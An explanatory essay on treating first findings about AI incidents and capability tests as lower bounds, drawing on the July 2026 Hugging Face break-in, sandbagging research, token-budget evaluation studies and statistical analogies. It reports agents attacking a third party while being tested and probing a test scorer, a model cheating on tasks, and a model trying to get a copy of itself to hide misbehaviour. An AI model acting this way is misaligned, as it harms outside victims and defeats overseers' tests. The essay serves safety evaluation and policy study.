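# Early evidence about AI incidents and capabilities as a lower bound on severity

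## The argument and the terms it uses

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that "a combination of OpenAI models" had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Five weeks later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 700 AI agents in the attack. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, and OpenAI had given them access to its records. OpenAI's first statement was not wrong, and the company called its findings preliminary. Three days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened (Fortune, 2026).

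Early evidence about AI is often incomplete. A company notices a misused account or a strange log entry, then finds more when it investigates further. A practical argument based on this pattern is that people who decide how to respond should treat early evidence as a minimum and act as though there is more to find. The argument applies mostly to rules that companies and governments write in advance, because nobody can work out on the first day of a case how much is still missing.

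The argument depends mainly on two terms. A *first finding* is the earliest confirmed evidence of an incident or a capability, before any full investigation. A *lower bound* is a value that the true quantity cannot be below. The true quantity may be slightly or far above it, so "at least 700" is compatible with both 701 and 7,000. The figure of 700 is itself limited because the investigators looked mostly at the days from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that related activity before and after those days fell outside the investigators' agreement with OpenAI.

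### Models, agents and tests

An AI model is a computer program that developers train by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the program gives useful output. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work on a task. It takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, and it can continue for a long time without a person intervening.

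One model can run as thousands of agents at once. OpenAI's later technical report on the break-in names two models, so "a combination of models" and "700 agents" are both correct. Part of the surprise in August came from the switch from counting models to counting agents. A reader of the July statement could have the right number of models in mind and still picture two or three programs at work instead of hundreds.

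A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. Developers usually run such tests before release to decide which safeguards a model needs. The agents in the July case were taking one called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect the models' real ability.

Even then, a score depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one testing configuration.

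### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an *AI incident* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. They list four sorts of harm:

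- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, to communities or to the environment

They use the term *AI hazard* for an event or situation that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

A *near miss*, an event that could have led to an incident, counts as a hazard under this scheme. For example, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, though someone else could have done a great deal of harm with the same access.

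Definitions differ on what separates an incident from a hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of more than 750 cases, defines incidents to include "near harm", according to its editors (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The same event can therefore count as an incident in one catalogue and a hazard in another.

The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards is hard to apply early in a case because it depends on whether harm has occurred, which may not yet be known. Suppose a company learns that someone has copied the weights of one of its models, and it knows of no victim. Based on the evidence it has, the company would classify the theft as a hazard. But if the thief has already used the model to hurt someone, it is in fact an incident.

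*Severity* means how bad an incident is, judged by its extent, the harm done, whether anyone can reverse it, and what caused it. Perset and Aranda put serious incidents in a separate category and allow that smaller incidents could add up to a serious one. Legal definitions of "serious" differ between countries.

### What an escalation rule does

An *escalation rule* states what evidence moves a case to a higher level of response. The higher level may involve waking a company's head of security, or one government formally asking another for help.

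Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a rule for handling AI incidents at the international level. The user answers a sequence of questions that leads to one of three outcomes: *escalate*, for cases that need coordination between countries; *alert*, for cases where a warning or some support is enough; and *discard*.

The first questions filter out cases where AI was not a cause or where existing law excludes the field, as it may with military uses. A short list of events then triggers escalation at once, even without confirmed harm: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a system. For everything else, the user checks whether the case belongs to a cluster with a shared cause, grades the harm on a five-level scale, and considers whether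 the harm is spreading across borders. Harm at level four or five that also crosses borders leads to escalation, and a near miss that exposes a weakness in other systems leads to an alert.

Gomez and colleagues tried the rule on ten documented cases. The result was escalate for five, alert for two (including Moltbook) and discard for three.

### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

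1. A first finding covers only part of what happened, or of what a model can do.
2. The missing part is usually large enough to matter.
3. Under rules that wait for confirmed severity, people respond to the found part alone.
4. Responding late to a severe case costs more than responding early to a mild one.

Therefore, escalation rules should assume more than investigators have confirmed.

Premise 1 is easiest to support when the finding is a test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because methods for drawing ability out of a model keep improving after the test. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) adds that outsiders with better tools, more computing power or different hunches about a model's strengths can draw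 out more ability than its developer did. The support is weaker for incidents. Paeth and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about cause, extent and severity is unavoidable in incident reports. This uncertainty leads to the main objection, which is that a first report can also be too high, because it includes events that never happened or credits AI with work that people did.

Premise 2 has to be stated separately because the missing part may not matter much. *Frontier Lag* cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results far more than differences between model versions. The July break-in also supports this premise, and Defense One covered it under the headline *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (2026). But a first account that holds up doesn't get a second headline, so the famous cases probably exaggerate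 how much is usually missing. OpenAI's update of 28 July slightly supports this objection. A week into its review, the company had found a small number of lesser cases but no other activity of the scale or severity of the Hugging Face break-in.

Premise 3 is about institutions. Gomez and colleagues found that under the two best-known AI laws with reporting duties, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, most of those duties apply only after harm has occurred. But the developer who sees the dangerous event often cannot see the harm, because it happens somewhere else, and the people who could assess the harm don't know about the event.

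Even a rule designed to catch more can drop a case at the first filter. One of the ten test cases was an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part, and the outcome was "discard". That decision may well have been right, but it rested entirely on what was known at the time. However, some rules require action before more cases appear, which counts against the premise. The World Health Organization's regulations, for example, oblige a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

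The fourth premise depends on some harms being irreversible. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that if a rule requires confirmed harm, cases such as stolen weights will typically be escalated only after severe and irreversible harm has spread, when it may be too late to intervene. The objection is that the premise compares one severe case with one mild case, while a rule applies to all the cases that look alike at the start, most of which may be mild.

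An invented example shows why this is serious. Suppose a needless early response to a mild case wastes 1 unit, and an early response to a severe case prevents 20 units of damage that a late one would not. If one case in ten is severe, responding early to all ten wastes 9 units and saves 20. If one case in fifty is severe, responding early to all fifty wastes 49 units and saves 20. Premise 4 is true in both scenarios, but the conclusion holds only in the first. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise about how often a mild-looking first finding belongs to a severe case.

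Practitioners already disagree along these lines. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025. Some participants wanted duties to apply before harm occurs, because certain harms spread fast and cannot be reversed. Others replied that such duties are burdensome, speculative and hard to defend politically. Participants also noted that reporting duties can be too narrow or too broad, and that overly broad ones create noise. Gomez and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a harm is so continuous and widespread that it constantly triggers escalation, making escalation meaningless.

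The conclusion also doesn't specify how much more to assume, because premises 1 and 2 establish only a direction. "Assume more" could mean keeping a file open for another week or shutting a system down.

### Three kinds of first finding

The argument treats all early evidence alike, but the evidence comes in three kinds that go wrong differently.

*Misuse* means people using a model to do harm. The first finding often comes from one company's records of its own users. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected and disrupted a campaign in which a state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. A company in that position can see what its own model did, but not what the group did with other tools or what happened to the victims afterwards. Some campaigns leave no trace with any developer. Gomez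 and Machado report that certain state-run influence campaigns came to light only through national intelligence work and investigative journalism. Investigators can also overstate misuse by giving AI a larger role than it had.

*Agent failure* occurs when an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. The developer usually has the records, but they are hard to interpret. Each agent leaves a separate record, so a joint effort by hundreds of agents can look like hundreds of small oddities. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The first explanation of the cause may also need correcting, along with the count. In July, OpenAI wrote that its models had sought the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, which suggests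 a broader attempt to defeat the test.

Testers normally find a *new capability* in an evaluation, before it has harmed anyone. The score can be too low because they stopped early or used weak tools. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* raises another possible cause, *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately scores below its ability. Reading a high score as a measure of danger is the opposite mistake. A system's effects also depend on the actions it is permitted to take, the people who use it and the safeguards around it (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*), and a test score gives little information about these.

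One event can be both an incident and evidence of a capability. OpenAI investigated the July break-in as a failure of its agents, and in the same statement cited it as evidence that cyber abilities already seen in tests carry over to real systems.

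## When a first finding is a lower bound and when it is not

### Bounds, estimates and confidence limits

A lower bound is a value that the true quantity cannot be below. People often confuse it with a *best estimate*, which is meant to be close to the true value but can be too high or too low. They also confuse it with a *confidence limit*, which comes from a statistical procedure whose results fall on the wrong side of the true value only a chosen fraction of the time, often 5%.

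In the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from serial numbers. A simplified version of their problem shows the difference between a lower bound, a best estimate and an upper limit. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures four at random, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. The factory has built at least 60 tanks, which is the lower bound. There are 56 uncaptured numbers below 60, an average gap of 14 per captured tank, and adding one more gap to 60 gives a best estimate of 74. The 95% upper confidence limit is about 125. If the factory had built more than that, four random captures would all be numbered 60 or lower less than 5% of the time.

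The figures of 74 and 125 both depend on the army capturing tanks at random. If the newest tanks stay far from the front, both figures will probably be too low, but the lower bound of 60 still holds. First findings about AI are rarely random samples, because they depend on what companies monitor and what testers think to test for. A first finding can therefore give a lower bound without giving a good estimate.

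### The two conditions

A first finding is a lower bound if what investigators found is real and further search can only add to it.

A finding supports a lower bound only if the event happened, it belongs to the case in question, and investigators count it only once. Suppose investigators attribute twelve fraud victims to one gang, and three turn out to be victims of another. All twelve people lost money, but the lower bound for the first gang is nine, not twelve.

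A first finding is a lower bound when it is a count or a maximum, because new evidence can raise these but cannot lower them. A share or an average can rise or fall, because each new case also changes the denominator. If the first finding is an explanation, new evidence can replace it entirely.

| Quantity | Effect of further search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed victims | Can only rise | Each new victim adds one |
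| Days from first to last confirmed activity | Can only rise | An earlier or later trace lengthens the period |
| Hardest task a model has genuinely solved | Can only rise | Later failures don't undo a success |
| Share of cases that are severe | Either way | New mild cases lower it, new severe ones raise it |
| Average harm per case | Either way | New cases may be above or below the average |
| Motive | May change entirely | New records can support a different explanation |
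| AI's causal role | Either way | People may have done more of the work than it seemed, or less |

Severity, as defined earlier, includes some quantities for which a first finding is a lower bound and others for which it is not. The known extent of an incident can only grow as investigators keep searching, but their explanation of its cause may change. A severity rating based on the worst confirmed harm can only rise, while one based on typical harm can also fall.

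Some counts depend on an explanation of how the events happened. "Forty companies attacked with AI" is a lower bound only if AI was used in all forty attacks. If investigators later learn that thirty of them didn't involve AI, the count drops to ten, even though all forty attacks happened. Some first reports about AI have been too high for this reason.

### Severe cases and mild ones

A count can be far too low while the share of severe cases is far too high. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 cases are severe. Severe cases attract attention, so people notice 80% of them but only 5% of the mild ones. They find 80 severe cases and 45 mild ones, 125 in all.

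The true count is 8 times the number found. Severe cases make up 64% of the found cases but only 10% of all cases. The undercount and the inflated share of severe cases both come mostly from the 855 mild cases that nobody noticed.

Multiplying every count by 8 would correct the total but give 640 severe cases when there are only 100. The correct factors are 1.25 for severe cases and 20 for mild ones.

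If a severe case does 50 units of harm and a mild one does 1, the found cases make up an eighth of all cases but account for more than two thirds of the harm (4,045 of 5,900 units). The average harm per case therefore appears to be 32 units when it is actually 5.9. Whether the missing cases matter depends on the decision. They add fairly little to the total harm, but leaving them out would badly mislead someone who wants to know how common a weakness is.

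Suppose a second search finds 400 more mild cases. The count rises to 525 and the severe share falls from 64% to 15%. Someone who followed only the share might think the situation had improved, although the actual incidents are the same and the known harm has increased.

Early evidence can also understate the share of cases that are severe, because skilled attackers may be harder to catch than clumsy ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are severe, and people notice 5% of the severe cases and 80% of the mild ones. They find 725 cases, of which 5 are severe, so the severe share looks like 0.7% instead of 10%. Without knowing which cases are easier to notice, we can't safely assume that an early severe share is too high or too low.

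Epidemiologists faced this problem in Mexico in April 2009, when a new strain of influenza was spreading and the authorities were mostly detecting severe cases. Mexico had 1,204 confirmed cases by 8 May. In *Use of Cumulative Incidence of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 in Foreign Travelers*, Lipsitch, Lajous and colleagues (2009) used data on foreign visitors, whose home countries were more likely to detect mild cases. They counted 283 infections among travellers who had spent a total of about 2.4 million days in Mexico. Mexico's residents spent about 3.2 billion days there in the same month, so if their daily risk was the same, they had about 375,000 infections. The estimate fell to 113,000 when the researchers removed possible clusters of travellers and assumed longer stays. Hospital admissions were about 2% of the larger estimate, and they concluded that severe disease was uncommon. By contrast,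 *Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death* put deaths alone at 2% of confirmed cases in Mexico, and attributed this high figure to surveillance that missed mild illness.

Lipsitch and colleagues call their range of 113,000 to 375,000 cases a lower bound because residents probably had more contact with infected people than visitors did, and because mild cases among travellers also went unreported. Strictly speaking, the range is a cautious estimate rather than a lower bound, because it depends on assumptions about exposure, and they acknowledge that extreme versions of those assumptions could roughly double or halve it. The count of 1,204 confirmed cases is a strict lower bound.

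Delay biases severity rates downward when cases are growing. Deaths come later than infections, so the deaths reported so far belong to an earlier, smaller number of cases. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives an example where death reports lag by three weeks and cases double every two weeks, which makes the death rate look too low by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. The same could happen with AI incidents if their number grows quickly and the harm takes time to surface. An early severity rate can contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

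### Why failures don't prove that an ability is absent

A model *can* do something if some combination of prompt, tools and computing budget leads it to succeed. One success is enough to show this, but failed attempts don't rule it out, because nobody can try every combination.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that success on an evaluation "conclusively establishes" an ability, but no evaluation can set an upper limit on what a model can do. They add that even the lower bound is narrow. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from the set.

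They give several reasons why the tests set no upper limit on what a model can do. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out all of a model's abilities, and new tools have often raised the scores of unchanged models. A model might also learn a missing skill during the task from the material it is given. Testers look only for the dangers they have thought of. Finally, a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Further training can make it show a known skill, but testers have no examples for drawing out a skill that no human has.

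Barnett and Thiergart concede that when testers assess misuse, their failure to find a danger is evidence of safety if they are better than human attackers at getting dangerous capabilities out of the model. This is because testers only need to find what those attackers could. Testers may have an advantage, such as versions of the model without safety training or permission to train it for the dangerous task. They lose most of this advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights, and a government's hackers may be much more capable than they are.

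### When elicitation can bound risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Joshua Clymer, uses the opposite definition, in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on some measure of risk for particular models in one deployment. The measure might be the number of hidden flaws a model inserts into a company's code each month. Testers build a similar task, get the best performance they can from the models, and use it to estimate the upper bound for the real deployment.

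For misuse, a team of testers stands in for the attackers. If the team is at least as capable as the attackers, its results set an upper limit on what they could do with the model. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model. The limit assumes that the deployment stays the same. When tools improve, the developer has to test again, and it can respond to a bad result only if the model is still on its own secure servers.

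It is harder to find a stand-in for a model that may behave differently once people rely on it. A developer can argue that the model is unlikely to sandbag because it can't work out how, because its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or because it doesn't fail easy questions while passing hard ones. Otherwise the developer can train the model on dangerous tasks until any sandbagging disappears. That second argument requires all of the following:

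- a model that sandbags in the final test also sandbags on the training tasks
- the training penalises poor performance, which requires graders who can recognise it
- the penalty actually removes the behaviour

Each of these can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other models, and collusion is one of the test tasks, the training does not address the sandbagging.

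### What a limited set of tests can certify

A third account, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is mathematical. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) define a capability as a property of a model's responses over a whole family of tasks, and ask when a limited number of questions can show that a model has it.

If testers know how often each task comes up and draw tasks at random in those proportions, they can estimate a model's average score to any accuracy, regardless of how the model works internally. By a standard formula, about 740 random tasks are enough to be within 5 percentage points of the true average with 95% confidence, even if the family contains billions of tasks. Testing several settings, such as different groups of users, takes more tasks. The number grows in proportion to the number of settings if they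 have nothing in common, but testers need far fewer if the settings overlap, because they can reuse the same tasks.

Certifying that a model *never* fails is much harder. Wu and colleagues compare a model that is always right with one that is wrong on a single block of questions at a random position. If testers ask *T* of *N* possible questions and the block contains *W* questions, the chance that any test question falls in the block is at most *T* × *W* / *N*. If this is a quarter or less, the testers see the same perfect record from both models at least three times out of four. Any number of errors they then report will be badly wrong for one of the two models.

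With a trillion possible questions and a block of 1,000, testers could ask 250 million questions and still not reliably distinguish the two models. The argument also works with success and failure swapped. A model might fail at a dangerous task on all but 1,000 of a trillion prompts, and testers would probably see only failures.

The result changes if testers know more about the model. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether certain digits in a string of zeros and ones add up to an odd or even number. Any wrong parity function gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a tester who asks twenty random questions would miss the error about once in a million times.

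### Where the three accounts disagree

Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can set upper bounds, while Redwood Research defines an evaluation as something that sets them. Much of this disagreement comes from using "upper bound" differently. Barnett and Thiergart mean a limit on everything a model could do with any tools and training anyone might devise, while Redwood Research means a limit on what a model will do in one fixed setting. Redwood Research accepts that no developer could find a substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. Both accept that more capable testers can set an upper bound on what less capable attackers will achieve.

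The main disagreement is about models that might hide their abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing cannot solve this under current methods, while Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". The theorem from Wu and colleagues rules out certainty when testers have only a model's answers and know little about its structure, which doesn't settle the disagreement. Redwood Research explicitly assumes more about the model, such as that sandbagging in the test would also appear in training. The disagreement therefore depends on whether those assumptions hold for real models and how sure a developer needs to be.

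There is some evidence that hidden abilities can be brought out. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to bring the abilities out without it. Further training worked best. But these models hid their abilities because they had been trained to, and a model that hides abilities for its own reasons might be harder to correct.

Other evidence favours caution, because it is now harder to argue that a model couldn't think of sandbagging. Clymer thought that models at the time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging. But METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, though METR found it reassuring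 that OpenAI had caught this.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, shows why deliberate hiding is so hard to detect. A model that can make every distinction its tester can make is able to answer as though it couldn't. If it imitates a weaker model exactly, the tester can't detect the hiding from its answers. Mahran concludes that a claim that a model lacks an ability assumes the model cooperated if the claim is based on behaviour alone.

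Redwood Research's approach is therefore more convincing for misuse by weaker attackers, as long as the weights stay secret, than for models that may be hiding something. Even then, the limit is a judgement that could be wrong. As a comment in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* points out, strict guarantees against future elicitation are out of reach, but forecasters can still give a range and act if its 95% upper limit crosses a danger line. That limit, like the 125 tanks, may also turn out to be wrong.

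### Cheating, leaked tests and rare successes

A high test score isn't a lower bound on ability if the model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the time a human needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

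The 270-hour figure doesn't meet the condition that the finding be real, because the model didn't do the tasks as set. The 11.3-hour figure is more cautious but still an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The lower bound is the hardest task that the model solved without cheating. Cheating does prove that the model can exploit flaws in its tests, but that is a different ability.

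Leaked tests raise a similar problem. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that test questions often end up in training data, either directly or in close paraphrase. A right answer then proves that the model can answer that question, but it may come from memory rather than skill. Testers can check for this with new questions of the same kind. Scores can also be too low for trivial reasons, such as a website blocking an agent from finishing a task it could otherwise complete. An average benchmark score can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability.

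Human help also affects what a success proves. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were. This result is a lower bound on what an agent can do with a little help, but it doesn't quite prove that the agent could have done the job alone.

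The last hard case is a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries. Whether it counts as capable depends on the definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a success rate below about 2.3% as inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) counts only stable patterns of performance, so under its definition a single result proves little either way. A common measure, pass@k, is much more lenient, since it is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as *k* grows, pass@k comes to measure only whether the chance of success is above zero.

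One genuine success is enough to set a lower bound on what is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about the success rate. If it came from 1,000 tries, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. How dangerous such a rare success is depends on the consequences of failing. An attacker who can try thousands of times unnoticed, and can easily tell when an attempt has worked, may not need a higher rate. At one success per thousand tries, 5,000 tries give a 99% chance of at least one success, though the same ability is nearly useless to an attacker who gets only one try.

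The success also has to be more than luck. Someone who guesses at random on five multiple-choice questions with four options each will get all five right about once in a thousand tries, so one perfect score in a thousand tries is not evidence of ability. But nobody writes a long, working computer program by guessing, so doing it even once is evidence of ability.

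## Why capability tests show less than a model can do

One genuine success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a test only records the successes that happen before it ends. A score can understate a model's ability for two reasons. Testers may do too little to bring the ability out, often by stopping early, or the model may perform worse than it could. The evidence for the first cause is much better because testers can check it by running the same model again for longer.

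### How a token budget cuts off long tasks

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the test stops it. Everything an agent does uses some of the budget, including typing commands, reading error messages and making plans.

Longer tasks take more steps and so more tokens. To measure how many more, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it with the time a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens needed rises in proportion to human time or a little more slowly. On its fitted curves, a task that takes a person 60 times as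 long needs between 18 and 60 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

A fixed budget allows a full attempt at short tasks but runs out first on the longest ones. An agent halfway through a long task then has to stop, and the test counts this as a failure.

A limit on tokens can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did on the six AISI cyber tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Once AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

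### AISI's studies of larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, published a first comparison of budgets. Each tested models released up to November 2025 on a selection of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps. Both used software that condensed the record of earlier steps so that an agent could continue after it would normally have filled its context window.

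In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, no agent solved about 8% of the tasks until the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is a little over 5 percentage points per doubling. A test limited to 2 million tokens would make that model look almost harmless.

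AISI says it ran enough attempts to show the effect but too few to give precise success rates. It also couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them.

AISI's later work estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the best current models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

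The 14-hour figure is uncertain. When AISI described these cyber tasks a little earlier, the longest took 12 hours, and success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a time horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14 hours comes from extending a fitted curve past the longest task. The increase is real, but "seven times" is only a rough measure of how much the smaller budget understates capability.

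The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because the newest models gain most from the extra tokens. The Decoder puts the doubling time at 67 to 91 days with the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days with the larger one. These rates may not last, but if they held for a year, time horizons would grow roughly 25-fold with the smaller budget and 280-fold with the larger one. A forecast based on the smaller budget would then be much further off at the end of the year than at the start.

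AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-running series. The limit keeps old and new models comparable and success rates low enough to measure. This is reasonable as long as readers know that the series tracks change under one set of conditions and understates what the models can do.

AISI also runs *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with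 more tokens.

No model has completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. In a test that stopped at 10 million, every model would have failed.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The new version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, but ten attempts are too few to show a real improvement. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A test result can therefore go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

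The ranges have no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Completing a range therefore shows only that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network once it has access. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

### Results in other subjects

Most of this evidence comes from hacking tasks, which might be unusual. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reanalysed AISI's cyber results, which brought the total to 12 models.

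Each of the six models made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five without. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and software summarised its earlier work when the record grew too long. McFadyen and colleagues kept these methods simple so that the results would be a lower bound on what more careful elicitation could achieve.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
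|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Where the usual token budget is a range, the table measures the gain from the top of that range. This is why it seems to conflict with AISI's summary, which reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on the two software tests by about 25%. Some published software tests already use budgets large enough to capture nearly all of that gain, while tests with budgets at the bottom of the range miss much of it.

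The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge were large on average but varied widely between models. The mathematics result is also fragile because it comes from only 12 problems, so each is worth about 8 percentage points.

Models improved most consistently on hacking tasks. On a set of 71 cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five had levelled off, apparently because it could do no more, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off close to the top of the scale.

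On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. A model giving medical advice has no comparable way to check its answers.

Even that plateau depends on how the tokens are used. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten separate attempts, the share of HealthBench tasks with an answer above a set standard rose from 50% to 78%, and the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions answered correctly rose from 42% to 61%. The higher scores count the best of the ten attempts, so a user would still have to recognise the best one.

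The scoring behind the main results is similarly lenient, because one correct answer among hundreds of submissions counts as a success. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer from the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The higher figure is too optimistic for someone with an open research question, because they have no answer key. It is more realistic for an attacker, who can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

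AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An older model's success on a task is therefore not a lower bound for its successor, and testers who skip the old tasks may assume the new model has abilities it has lost.

### What larger budgets cost

Testers can afford large token budgets for a single set of tasks. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. Most of Irregular's attempts cost less than $20, though a few of the hardest approached $100.

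Each doubling of the budget produces about the same improvement, so four more improvements of that size require 16 times the budget. The longest tasks can also require far larger budgets. AISI cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens in that test on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A tester can sensibly stop at the lowest point, but an attacker who badly wants a particular result may keep paying well beyond it.

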